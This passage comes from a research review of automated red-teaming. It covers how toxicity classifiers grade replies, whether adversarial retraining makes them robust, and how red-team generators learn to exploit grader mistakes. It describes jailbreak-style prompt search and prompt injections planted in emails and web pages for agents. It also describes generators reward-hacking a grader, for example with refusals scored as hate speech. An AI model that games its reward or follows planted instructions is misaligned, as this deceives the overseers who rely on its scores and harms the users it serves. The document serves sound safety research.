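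Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that human and automated red-teaming together uncovered novel issues before release. These issues could still be new examples of known categories, and the two methods share the credit for finding them.

The instructions people write also limit what a generator looks for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and then ran 22,500 attacks in which only the instructions and the tested model varied. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the tested model (1.31). They conclude that the range of risks an exercise covers is a design decision, and that an exercise can't rule out harms its instructions left out. Attacks succeeded slightly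 more often when the instructions named only a general type of harm (18.3%) than when they named one specific harm (17.3%). But the study counted successful attacks, so it doesn't show whether broad instructions led to more kinds of harm.

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks that are new in form from harms that are new in content. They work partly at Sangfor, a Chinese security company whose guard model screens customers' chatbot traffic, and they learned of new harms mainly from customers. A bank, for instance, might notice that the guard was letting through requests for help with gambling.

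They also search live traffic for categories that no one has reported. Their program converts each conversation $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ and measures its average distance from the ten most similar training examples:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{x'}\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\bigr)$$

It keeps conversations that are further from the training examples than 99% of those examples are from one another, and groups similar ones together. Once a group has at least 30 members, people decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in what customers talk about, or noise. A generator writes thousands of examples of a category only after people have confirmed and described it.

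The three new categories in their tests were gambling help, dangerous safety advice and false claims about which country a territory belongs to. None of these is toxicity in the usual sense, but they show how classifiers handle unfamiliar categories. On the territorial claims, eight open guard models had F1 scores between 0 and 0.27. The claims needed no disguise because they read like ordinary trivia. For the same reason, a rival system that adapts when it detects unusual input never reacted to the territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice. The guard models' low scores partly reflect a difference in policy, since a model built elsewhere may have no rule about territory.

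Human red-teamers at Microsoft do similar work. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), they explore what new capabilities might make possible, such as using a more persuasive chatbot to manipulate someone, and help define the harm before any benchmark for it exists. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, red-teamers said that testing known categories again finds fewer problems because developers who know the categories in advance strengthen their systems against them.

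A better experiment could settle the open question of whether a current model could do this work unaided. The experimenters would train a classifier on data with one category of offence removed, and give a generator no examples of that category and no list that names it. People who didn't know which category was missing would then judge whether each successful text was toxic and what kind of offence it contained.

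## Does retraining on generated attacks make classifiers robust?

Adversarial training means retraining a classifier on correctly labelled examples built to fool it. It usually runs as a loop. People or a generator attack the classifier and keep the texts it gets wrong, annotators confirm the correct labels, and the developer retrains the classifier. The attackers then try to fool the retrained version. This tests whether they can still find attacks that work, since the classifier will probably recognise the ones it was just trained on. Retraining on misspelt text worked best when the misspellings were predictable, and most of the attacks below are less predictable.

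Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, put the share of attacked examples into the training objective as a parameter, $\alpha$. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\Bigl[\alpha\,L\bigl(f_\theta(x'_i),y_i\bigr)+(1-\alpha)\,L\bigl(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $x_i$ is an original text with label $y_i$, $x'_i$ is the attacked version, and $L$ is a loss such as cross-entropy. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary training, and $\alpha=0.5$ counts both versions equally. The best attack depends on the current weights, so training alternates between updating the weights and generating new attacks. Both terms use the same label, $y_i$, which is correct only if the attack preserved it.

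### People as attackers

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) ran this loop with crowd workers in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They started with a BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments and asked workers for messages that it would mark as safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two attempts per point. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages per round, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. From the second round on, messages had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. This added requirement explains little of the fall, because fewer than 1% of messages fooled only the latest classifier.

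For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. A classifier trained on these ordinary messages had an F1 of 41.8 (out of 100) on test messages from the three rounds of attacks, while one trained on the same amount of attack data reached 67.6. The difference therefore came from what the attacks contained. In samples of 100, 13% of the ordinary messages had profanity and none of the first-round attacks did, while negation was about twice as common in the attacks.

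Workers then saw part of a conversation and wrote an offensive reply to it. Their average score against the best classifier rose to 2.89, though the 76.8% pass rate reported in the study's appendix implies about 4.7 points for two attempts. "Reading the menu doesn't count" is rude only as a reply to someone who has just said they love reading. The classifier read one message at a time, so more training on single messages couldn't have taught it to catch replies like this. After retraining on the dialogue attacks, a version that read the conversation had an F1 of 66.4, compared with 59.0 for one that didn't.

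In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) did this on a larger scale, with 20 trained annotators and 41,255 texts. Their first target was a RoBERTa model trained on about 469,000 texts from 11 public datasets.

| Round | Texts | All texts misclassified | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
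| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The overall error rate halved and then stopped falling. The annotators were getting better at attacking, so the classifier may have improved even after the rate stopped falling. But it still misclassified 40.1% of implicit hate in the second round and 44.5% in the fourth, compared with about 18% of threats in both rounds.

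On HateCheck, the suite of paired hateful and harmless sentences, accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. Part of that gain may have come from training on similar cases, because annotators in the second round worked from a list of known weaknesses much like those HateCheck covers. On test texts from the fourth round, the last classifier had an F1 of only 76.

### Machines that imitate human attackers

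Vidgen's annotators worked over four months at £16 an hour, which few developers could afford to repeat for every new version of a classifier. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tried to generate more attacks from ones that people had already written. They trained T5, a small language model, to complete a human attack given its first half and its label. In a second method, a simple classifier also steered T5 towards the intended label as it chose each token. T5 performed about as well as BERT, the classifier being attacked, so any gain would come from the extra examples rather than from a better model's knowledge.

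They tested both methods on Vidgen's dataset, imitating the second round and treating the third and fourth as future attacks. The table gives AUC.

| Generated examples added to training | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| TextFooler's word substitutions | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Imitation | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Imitation with steering | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

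Retraining on generated examples that imitated one round of attacks helped a lot on that round. On later rounds, only the steered version did better than retraining without generated examples. The difference was 0.02, about one standard error over three runs, so it could be chance.

The gains were clearer on a logical inference benchmark, where steered imitation raised accuracy on two future rounds from 32.5% to 43.4% and from 29.4% to 39.9%. The task has three possible answers, so the classifier was initially no better than guessing.

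Sinha and colleagues also checked the labels of 100 generated inference examples per method. The labels were correct for 78% of the steered imitations, 51% of TextFooler's examples and only 39% of the plain imitations. Yet training on plain imitations improved accuracy on future rounds about as much as training on steered ones. Training on TextFooler's examples brought no clear improvement, even though the original classifier misclassified 96% of the correctly labelled ones. The researchers have no explanation for this, but it suggests that attack success rate is a poor guide to which attacks are worth training on. They didn't repeat the label check for hate speech, and nobody ran new attacks against the retrained classifiers.

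### Other attacks and other data

Bespalov and colleagues attacked their classifiers again after retraining them. On the Davidson tweets, training on ToxicTrap's output cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 11%. On Wikipedia comments, the rate fell only from 99% to 60% for the simple classifier and to 72% for the multilabel one, although the attack needed about twice as many queries.

Another version of the tweet classifier was trained on five older attacks, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug, but not on ToxicTrap. ToxicTrap succeeded against it only 6% of the time. This is good evidence that protection can carry over between similar attacks. All six attacks misspell words or swap in synonyms, so the result is little evidence of protection against paraphrase or style shift.

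Protection carried over much less well between datasets in *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining* (2022). Omar and Mohaisen retrained three classifiers on attacked tweets from an irony dataset, then attacked the classifiers on two other datasets, one of hate speech and one of offensive language. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Model | Irony, before and after | Hate, before and after | Offensive, before and after |
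|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13% → 78% | 13% → 22% | 8% → 17% |
| RoBERTa | 15% → 70% | 12% → 19% | 7% → 13% |
| CNERG | 11% → 63% | 12% → 17% | 5% → 12% |

Omar and Mohaisen attribute this to change in the data over time, but they switched to datasets with different labels, such as irony instead of hate, and tested no later data. The irony scores also seem to come from held-out examples of the earlier attack, while the other scores come from new attacks on the retrained models. This difference would exaggerate the gap.

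Vidgen and colleagues provide a better test of performance on later data, because their labels kept the same meaning from round to round. Retraining on the first round doubled F1 on unseen texts from that round, from 45 to 90. But F1 fell from 66 to 63 on texts from the third round and stayed at 61 on the fourth. What the classifier learned from the first round did not help once the annotators changed their methods and began drawing on real hate sites. Training on the second round as well raised F1 on the fourth to 75.

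### Switching off an attention head

Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for a fix that needs no retraining. They studied BERT and RoBERTa models with 144 attention heads each, which are small components that pass information between the words of a text. They set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how the classifier's errors on attacked texts changed. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, switching off a single head raised accuracy on successfully attacked texts by 70.4 points from almost zero.

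The study compared switching off the two most vulnerable heads with gradient-based adversarial training, which makes small changes to the numbers that represent the words, and with data augmentation, which adds attacked texts to the training data. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy.

| Remedy | Wikipedia, ordinary | Wikipedia, attacked | ToxiGen, ordinary | ToxiGen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
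| None | 94.5% | 0.0% | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Two heads off | 93.9% | 73.1% | 85.5% | 29.8% |
| Gradient-based training | 94.9% | 69.0% | 86.9% | 38.7% |
| Augmentation | 83.6% | 59.1% | 86.5% | 58.9% |

Switching off the single most important head lowered accuracy by 11.6 points on a test set that was half toxic. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that this head mainly detects toxicity, so removing it makes the classifier more lenient. Switching off heads looks like the best remedy for the Wikipedia comments because it lowers ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 points, but only 7.9% of those comments were toxic.

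Leniency also explains much of the 70.4 points. As with BERT, most of the attack's successes (at least 76% here) were harmless comments that the classifier had wrongly flagged. A program that labelled every comment harmless would have scored 92% on the ordinary texts and at least 76% on the attacked ones, where RoBERTa scored lower with one or two heads switched off. The head is a weak point in the model, but this test can't show that switching it off would stop people from getting toxic comments past the classifier.

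ToxiGen is a fairer test because about half of its texts are toxic. Augmentation worked best there, and it didn't reduce accuracy on unattacked texts. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's explanation is that the Wikipedia classifiers depend heavily on one attention head, while the ToxiGen classifiers rely on many. The different shares of toxic text may also contribute. Gradient-based training was also unstable on the Wikipedia comments: RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked texts was 69% after one pass through the training data and 12% after the second.

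The benefit of switching off two heads varied with the group a text mentioned. On ToxiGen, it ranged from 9.8 points for texts about Chinese people to 43.2 for texts about Native Americans. For BERT on the Wikipedia comments, it was 49.7 points for comments mentioning Black people and 57.5 for those mentioning white people. Larger gains, of up to 100 points, came from groups with fewer than 30 attacked texts. The attack had already brought overall accuracy close to zero, so these figures mostly show that switching off the heads helped some groups more than others, although the researchers describe the differences as unequal vulnerability.

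### Training on paraphrases

Liu and colleagues trained a detector on paraphrases written by a language model. Their detector looks for malicious instructions rather than toxicity. The web pages and emails that an AI agent reads may contain planted instructions, such as one to send money to a stranger, and the detector removes them before the agent sees them. The language model paraphrased planted instructions without any information about the detector, which takes much less computation than searching for versions that fool it.

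The test used a stronger attacker that kept rewriting its instructions based on how the defended agent responded. On one benchmark, this attacker succeeded in 8% of cases against a detector trained without paraphrases. Adding enough paraphrases to the training data reduced the rate to 0%, but the agent also completed somewhat fewer legitimate tasks. Training on simple paraphrases therefore gave some protection against an attack the detector had never seen.

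For banking tasks, a large $\alpha$ greatly reduced successful attacks with almost no loss of usefulness. For tasks on GitHub, the code-hosting site, a large $\alpha$ made the agent much less useful and stopped few additional attacks, so Liu and colleagues recommend keeping $\alpha$ near zero there. A developer would have to choose $\alpha$ by testing on the kind of text the classifier will handle.

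### More false positives and wrong labels

In the Dinan experiment, retraining on three rounds of attacks cut the classifier's precision on ordinary Wikipedia comments from 85.3% to 71.4% and raised its recall from 81.5% to 86.1%. For every 100 offensive comments, the original classifier caught about 82 and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones, while the retrained one caught about 86 and wrongly flagged 35. All the attacks were offensive messages that looked harmless, and the harmless examples added alongside them were friendly small talk, so the new data contained few harmless texts that look offensive.

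Contrast texts can give a classifier practice at telling hateful sentences from similar harmless ones. They are made by changing an existing text as little as possible while reversing its label, as in "Left-handed people are a menace" and "Left-handed people are not a menace". From the second round on, they made up half of Vidgen's data. The classifier trained on first-round attacks, before contrast texts were added, got 91% of HateCheck's hateful sentences right but only 67% of the harmless ones, and it did worse on the harmless ones than the version before it. After two more rounds, it got 95% of the hateful sentences and 93% of the harmless ones right. The later data differed in other ways too, but contrast texts are the most likely reason that errors on harmless sentences fell so far.

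Wrong labels can also produce false positives. ToxicTrap's examples keep their original labels in training even when the attack has removed the insult, so retraining teaches the classifier to flag some harmless sentences. The risk is greater with paraphrased insults, because the retraining loop collects successful paraphrases, and most of those checked in HateBench were less hateful than the originals. Liu's paraphrases are probably mislabeled less often, because an instruction to send money remains malicious even when worded politely.

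Human checking reduces the problem but is slow and doesn't settle every case. Three to five people checked each original text that fooled Vidgen's classifier in the later rounds. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.82 in the second round but only 0.52 in the fourth, when the attacks more closely resembled real hate speech.

A retrained classifier may also learn the writing habits of whoever wrote the attacks. Some of Vidgen's annotators had reused one sentence pattern and changed only the name of the group, which made their texts easy to recognise after retraining. The classifier scored well on new texts by annotators whose work it had trained on, and much worse on texts by other people. The researchers banned the patterns and took about half of each test set from annotators who had written none of the training data. For machine-written attacks, the equivalent is to test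 the classifier on attacks from a generator whose output it was not trained on.

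## How does automated red-teaming use a classifier as its grader?

In automated red-teaming, a generator writes prompts, the tested model replies, and the classifier scores the replies. The scores can guide the next prompts. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) built an early version of this loop in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Until then, red teams had mostly paid people to write the test questions, which limited how many they could try.

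### One pass through the loop

Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The red-team generator, also Gopher, writes a question $x$, and the chatbot writes a reply $y$. The grader then estimates $r(x,y)$, the probability that the reply is offensive. The reply counts as a failure if the estimate is at least 0.5.

The grader was a smaller Gopher model with 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. It labelled 84.5% of test messages correctly, compared with 85.1% for an older classifier. They chose it for its higher F1 (87.5 against 80.8), but the two F1 scores can't both describe the offensive class of the same test set. If they did, the grader's F1 and accuracy would imply that at least 54% of the messages were offensive,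 and the older classifier's would imply at most 46%. One F1 score probably describes the safe class, in which case the two classifiers were about equally good.

The generator, the tested model and the grader all came from the same model family. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that language models pick up biases from their training data, and that these biases limit both the generator and the grader.

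A simple rule can grade replies for some harms. The researchers also had the generator ask for phone numbers, and a pattern-matching program found phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies. A reply's tone doesn't affect this kind of matching, but offensiveness has no fixed pattern to match.

### Four ways to choose the next question

In the simplest method, sampling, the generator continues a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and the researchers keep whatever it writes up to the question mark. They collected 500,000 different questions this way, and the grader flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. Sampling doesn't use the grader's scores to write new questions.

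Few-shot selection puts five earlier questions into the generator's prompt as examples to imitate. The program picks them at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the classifier's score for the reply to a question and $T$ is 0.1. A question whose reply scored 0.9 is therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1. Supervised training instead fine-tunes the generator on the questions that led to flagged replies.

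Reinforcement learning starts from the fine-tuned generator and rewards each new question according to the score of its reply:

$$R=-\log\bigl(1-r(x,y)\bigr)$$

A score of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69, a score of 0.9 gives 2.3 and a score of 0.99 gives 4.6. Raising the score from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much reward as raising it from 0 to 0.9, so the generator gets the most reward from replies that the grader scores close to 1. Text without a question mark gets a reward of −3.

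With this reward alone, the generator could end up repeating its single best question. The researchers therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the language of the starting model. Training minimises

$$\alpha\,D_{KL}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{RL}$$

where $L_{RL}$ is the reinforcement-learning loss and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the generator's next-word probabilities have moved from those it started with. A smaller $\alpha$ allows more drift.

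| Source of questions | Replies flagged | Questions flagged | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot selection | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised training | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
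| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

With the weakest penalty, the classifier flagged over 40% of replies, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Most were versions of "If you were invisible, what would you do?" One printed reply to a related question chose invisibility as a superpower because it is useful for spying on people, which many readers would probably find cheeky rather than offensive. The same classifier supplied the reward and produced every percentage in the table, so the rise from 3.7% to 42.3% is in flagged replies, and the true rise in offensive ones could be smaller.

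The flagged replies were still useful for finding faults. Perez and colleagues looked for phrases that often appeared in them and traced one joke about dyslexia to the chatbot's training data, where it occurred 546 times. A developer could delete the joke before training the next version.

### Where the grader's mistakes enter

How much damage a wrong score does depends on how the method uses it.

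| Method | The grader misses an offensive reply | The grader flags a harmless reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The failure is missing from the count. | The count is too high. |
| Few-shot selection | The question rarely serves as an example. | The generator imitates a useless question. |
| Supervised training | The question is left out of the training data. | The generator trains on a useless question. |
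| Reinforcement learning | The question earns almost nothing. | The question earns a full reward, and the generator writes more like it. |

With sampling, a grading mistake affects one reply, but with the other three methods it also changes which questions come next. A grader that misses polite contempt will therefore steer those methods away from questions that provoke it.

Some of the weaknesses described in earlier sections matter more here than others. Disguised spelling should be rare in a tested model's replies, because the model usually spells correctly and isn't set up to get past the grader. Style matters more, because chatbots tend to be courteous. Swear words and the names of groups can still cause false positives.

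Group names are a particular problem when a red team compares groups. Perez and colleagues put thousands of generated group names into the same question templates and measured how often the chatbot's replies were offensive. They concluded that the chatbot spoke less favourably of majority groups, such as white men, than of some minorities. If the grader's score also depends on the name, part of that difference comes from the grader. Perez and colleagues recommend this method only for finding possible biases that people then review.

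Perez and colleagues say that a grader that produces many false positives should only pick out candidates for people or other classifiers to check. They consider false negatives worse, because the red team may miss whole kinds of failure. Checking the flagged replies can't reveal those failures, because the grader didn't flag them.

### Reading the reply without the question

Perspective scores each text on its own, so it can't recognise replies that are offensive only as an answer to what came before, like those that Dinan's crowd workers wrote. Perez and colleagues rejected Perspective because they saw that classifiers were inaccurate when they ignored the earlier conversation, though they give no figures.

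A grader that reads the conversation can learn misleading cues from it. When the researchers applied theirs to the generator's questions, it flagged 3.5 times as many questions as replies. In the training conversations, a person trying to cause trouble always wrote first, so odd-numbered messages were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as even-numbered ones, and the grader had learned to use a message's position as a cue. The researchers added the message "Hello" before each question, which moved the question to an even position, and the number of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5. The same cue may have made the grader flag too few of the chatbot's replies, which always came second, and the fix didn't change that.

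The grader's use of context also makes the results on longer conversations harder to interpret. In exchanges of up to 16 messages, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, and an offensive message made later ones more likely to be offensive. The chatbot may well have copied the tone of earlier messages. But the grader also processed those messages, so an insult near the start could have raised its scores for harmless replies later.

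### What a lower threshold buys and costs

To reduce false negatives, Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the classifier's threshold and accepting more false positives. When offensive replies are rare, this can produce many false positives. In an invented example, a tested model has written 500,000 replies, of which 10,000 are offensive.

| Threshold | Offensive replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Precision |
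|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4,000 | 490 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 7,000 | 4,900 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 9,000 | 24,500 | 27% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 flags 2,000 more offensive replies but also adds 19,600 false positives. At 30 seconds per reply, checking the extra flags takes 180 hours, which may be worthwhile before a major release but not after every small update. The remaining 1,000 offensive replies score below 0.2, perhaps because they lack any features the grader associates with offence. Lowering the threshold further to catch them would also flag far more harmless replies.

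The threshold also affects the search for failures less than it affects the number counted. It determines which questions go into supervised training, but few-shot selection and reinforcement learning use the probability itself. If a red team lowers the threshold after a reinforcement-learning run, it will count more failures among the replies it already has, but this won't change where its generator searched.

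Choosing a threshold is harder still if nobody knows what the score means. According to Hartmann and colleagues, studies that use Perspective often pick a threshold such as 0.7 without justification, or don't report one. They also dispute that its score represents the share of readers who would object. Jigsaw's technical documentation says that the scores are normalised against a dataset that is half toxic. If a score $s$ is the probability of toxicity in such a dataset, the odds for a tested model whose replies are toxic at a rate $\pi$ are

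$$\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

With $\pi$ at 2%, a reply that scores 0.7 has about a 5% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 has about a 16% chance. Reading 0.7 as "probably toxic" can therefore be very misleading, although the calculation relies on the doubtful assumption that the tested model's replies otherwise resemble the texts in that dataset.

### A grader built from the tested model's own output

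In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) object to starting with a ready-made classifier. They argue that if a classifier can already recognise the harmful replies, a developer could use it to filter the model's output, and red-teaming would add little. This is a good argument against red-teaming only to collect bad replies, but it is weaker when the aim is to repair the model, because a filter would not have led anyone to the joke in Gopher's training data.

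One proposal is for the red team to build the grader as part of the exercise. The red team first samples the tested model's output, sorts it into clusters of similar texts and draws equally from each, so that common subjects don't crowd out rare ones. People then label the sample, which forces them to decide what counts as a failure, and the red team trains a classifier on the labels. It then trains a prompt generator by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines the classifier's score and a bonus for varied prompts.

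Casper and colleagues first tried this on toxicity, sampling 80,000 sentences from GPT-2-xl, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human labellers and counted a sentence as toxic if its score was at least 0.1. Fewer than 1% of the sentences reached that threshold.

The graders trained on these labels correctly classified more than 99% of the non-toxic sentences and 76% of the toxic ones. If the toxic sentences they missed were randomly distributed, the generator would still find most kinds of toxic output, but if they were concentrated in one kind, such as veiled insults, it would get little reward for finding that kind. The study doesn't report which sentences the graders missed.

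Even if the graders were right about "more than 99%" of harmless sentences, they could still produce many false positives. If exactly 1% of the 80,000 sentences were toxic and the graders were right about exactly 99% of the harmless ones, they would flag 608 toxic sentences and 792 harmless ones.

After training, the generator's prompts raised the share of toxic output from under 1% to 31%, according to the classifier that had supplied the labels. This is slightly better evidence than a count by the grader itself, but the grader had learned to imitate that classifier, so the two probably share many mistakes. No human readers checked the result. Because the threshold was 0.1, some of the 31% may be only mildly toxic.

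Their other experiment tested a version of GPT-3 for false statements, and compared a purpose-built grader with one trained on an existing dataset, CREAK. Two people labelled each of 20,000 statements the model had written as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. They needed the third label for opinions, vague remarks and obscure facts. CREAK contains only true and false claims.

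With the CREAK grader, the share of output flagged as false rose from 61% to 95%, but the output showed no apparent tendency to be false. Much of it was toxic or violent text that made no factual claim. The grader had only two labels, and its training data contained no text that fell outside both. With the purpose-built grader, the flagged share rose from 30% to 74%, and the generator produced prompts about American politics that led to apparent misinformation.

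A red team choosing between these graders by ordinary accuracy would probably have picked the wrong one. On their own test data, the CREAK graders recognised 75% of false statements and the purpose-built ones only 44%, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the test sets differed and one task had an extra label.

The purpose-built grader's success is less certain than the other grader's failure. Hardly any of its training statements were political, and many of the printed outputs are garbled fragments that are hard to call true or false. Casper and colleagues believe the grader generalised to a new subject. It may instead have misclassified unfamiliar text, and they report no human labels for the final output to settle the question.

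They also trained graders on labels from ChatGPT, which matched the human labels for about 54% of the statements. These graders failed in much the same way as the CREAK grader. For toxicity, the equivalent of their method would be to have people label the tested model's own replies, including refusals and harmless swearing, instead of relying on a classifier trained on forum comments.

### Evolving prompts with Perspective as the scorer

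Recent systems often replace reinforcement learning with evolutionary search, which keeps the prompts that score best, rewrites them and tests the new versions. In *How Toxic Can You Get?*, Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) start with one prompt, have a language model rewrite it in five ways, and continue with whichever version draws the reply that Perspective scores as most toxic. Psychologists and psychotherapists rated the replies from this search as significantly more toxic than those from rival methods. Perspective's scores therefore guided the search towards text that people also found toxic, at least compared with the other methods' replies.

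Their results also show that Perspective can miss harmful replies that aren't rude. AutoDAN, a rival method that looks for prompts the tested model won't refuse, had the lowest refusal rate but drew replies with much lower toxicity scores. A red team that used only Perspective would count a polite explanation of how to break into a computer network as safe.

*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) evolves a population of prompts, starting with 100 questions from datasets of harmful requests. At each step, the program picks two or three parent prompts and has Llama 3.1, an open language model with eight billion parameters, rewrite or combine them. The same model, run separately, answers the new prompts, and Perspective's toxicity score for each answer becomes the prompt's fitness. Prompts that score at least 70% of the current best form an elite, and the program always picks at least one parent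 from this group. It discards prompts that score 3% of the best or less. Each run lasts 50 generations.

The twelve ways of making new prompts include synonyms, paraphrase, typing errors and changes of style. Attacks on a target classifier use similar edits, but here the program edits the question, and the new question need not mean the same as the old one. One rewrite turned a question about how to avoid being manipulated in a business deal into one about how to manipulate. Replacing words with synonyms or antonyms was the most efficient type of edit. For every type, the average new prompt scored lower than its parents, and only 2% to 8% of new prompts joined the elite, so the search progresses through rare high scores, some of which may be Perspective's mistakes.

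The 437 elite prompts from all runs had an average score of 0.342 and a highest score of 0.60. The average was below 0.40, which Perspective once gave as its limit for "unlikely to be considered toxic", and the search found no toxic replies by the 0.7 threshold that some studies use. The scores may be low because the model was well trained, because Perspective missed offence that depended on the question, or both. There is no way to tell without human ratings of the replies.

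Shelar and Desell then tried the 437 prompts once on each of six other models. The average score fell to between 0.158 and 0.240, a drop of 30% to 54%. Qwen 2.5 had the highest average and a small Llama 3.2 model the lowest. The two Llama 3.2 models gave refusals or other invalid replies to 26% and 44% of the prompts, compared with about 1% or less for the other four, which would explain some of the difference. Shelar and Desell nevertheless conclude that the prompts transferred best within the Llama family.

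The prompts were probably less specific to Llama 3.1 than the drop suggests. That model's replies vary between attempts, but the search scored each new prompt only once and kept those that scored well. When the same prompt turned up more than once, the researchers used its highest score. Some prompts will have scored well by luck, so their scores would probably have fallen on a second attempt even with Llama 3.1. Rerunning them on that model would have provided a fair baseline.

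A follow-up paper, *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026), tests a version of the method that maintains several groups of similar prompts at once. Its peak score was about 0.73, compared with 0.47 for the original method over the same number of generations. Only the most extreme scores improved, as the 95th percentile was 0.30 with the groups and 0.31 without them. Perspective also helps to define the groups, since 30% of the distance between two prompts comes from its scores for their replies. The program can therefore treat two replies that are offensive in different ways as similar if Perspective misses both. Shelar and Desell name the reliance on a single scorer as a limitation.

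Perspective is also an awkward grader because developers use it to filter training data as well as to evaluate models. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. If a developer removes only the text that Perspective flags, the model may learn from the offensive text it missed, and Perspective then rates the model's replies as harmless. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts ahead of the service's closure. The archive will help researchers check old benchmarks, but it can't replace Perspective in an evolutionary search, which produces new replies at every step.

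## Do red-team generators learn to exploit the grader's mistakes?

Red-team generators learn to earn high scores through the grader's mistakes instead of by eliciting real harm, at least when the grader makes the same mistake repeatedly and real failures are hard to find. This is reward exploitation, often called reward hacking.

### Why optimisation favours error

Write the grader's score $s$ for a reply $y$ as its true harm $h$ plus an error $e$:

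$$s(y)=h(y)+e(y)$$

In an ordinary batch of replies, positive and negative errors may roughly cancel out. But a generator looks for the highest scores, and those replies tend to have large positive errors as well as more harm. If harm and error vary independently and both follow bell curves, the share of an unusually high score's excess over the average that comes from error is, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

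Suppose the harm in a crude chatbot's replies has four times the variance of the grader's error. Error then makes up 20% of the excess. Safety training makes nearly all replies harmless, so harm varies much less. If the variance of harm falls to a quarter of the error's, error makes up 80% of the excess, even though the grader hasn't changed.

Reinforcement learning adds to the problem when particular questions reliably produce errors. In an invented example, a generator can ask two types of question. Type A draws truly toxic replies 30% of the time, and the grader flags exactly those. Type B asks about the history of rude words and draws harmless replies that mention slurs, 60% of which the grader flags. With a penalty for drifting from its starting model, the generator that does best in training asks question $x$ with probability

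$$p(x)\propto p_{\text{start}}(x)\,e^{\bar r(x)/\beta}$$

as *Active Attacks* explains. Here $\bar r(x)$ is the question's average reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the generator starts with equal numbers of both types and $\beta$ is 0.1, training makes type B $e^{3}$, or about 20, times as common as type A.

| | Type A | Type B | Replies flagged | Replies truly toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
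| Before training | 50% | 50% | 45% | 15% |
| After training | 5% | 95% | 59% | 1.4% |

The reported success rate rises while the true rate falls by 90%. This happens if the grader flags one kind of harmless reply more often than the tested model produces real failures, even if the grader is accurate overall.

### Refusals that scored as hate speech

The clearest example comes from *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (2024), in which Lee, Kim and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to write prompts for testing five models. The grader was a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier for the two models without safety training, GPT-2 and Dolly, and Llama Guard for the safety-trained Llama and Gemma models. The RoBERTa classifier came from the project in which Vidgen and colleagues retrained classifiers on human attacks.

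They explain in an appendix why they used different graders. When they trained the generator against Llama 2 with RoBERTa as the grader, it produced prompts that earned high scores without drawing toxic replies. They print four examples, three of which ask for ways to harm an invented group. Llama 2 politely refused all four. RoBERTa scored these exchanges between 0.72 and 0.96, and Llama Guard scored them between 0.00 and 0.02.

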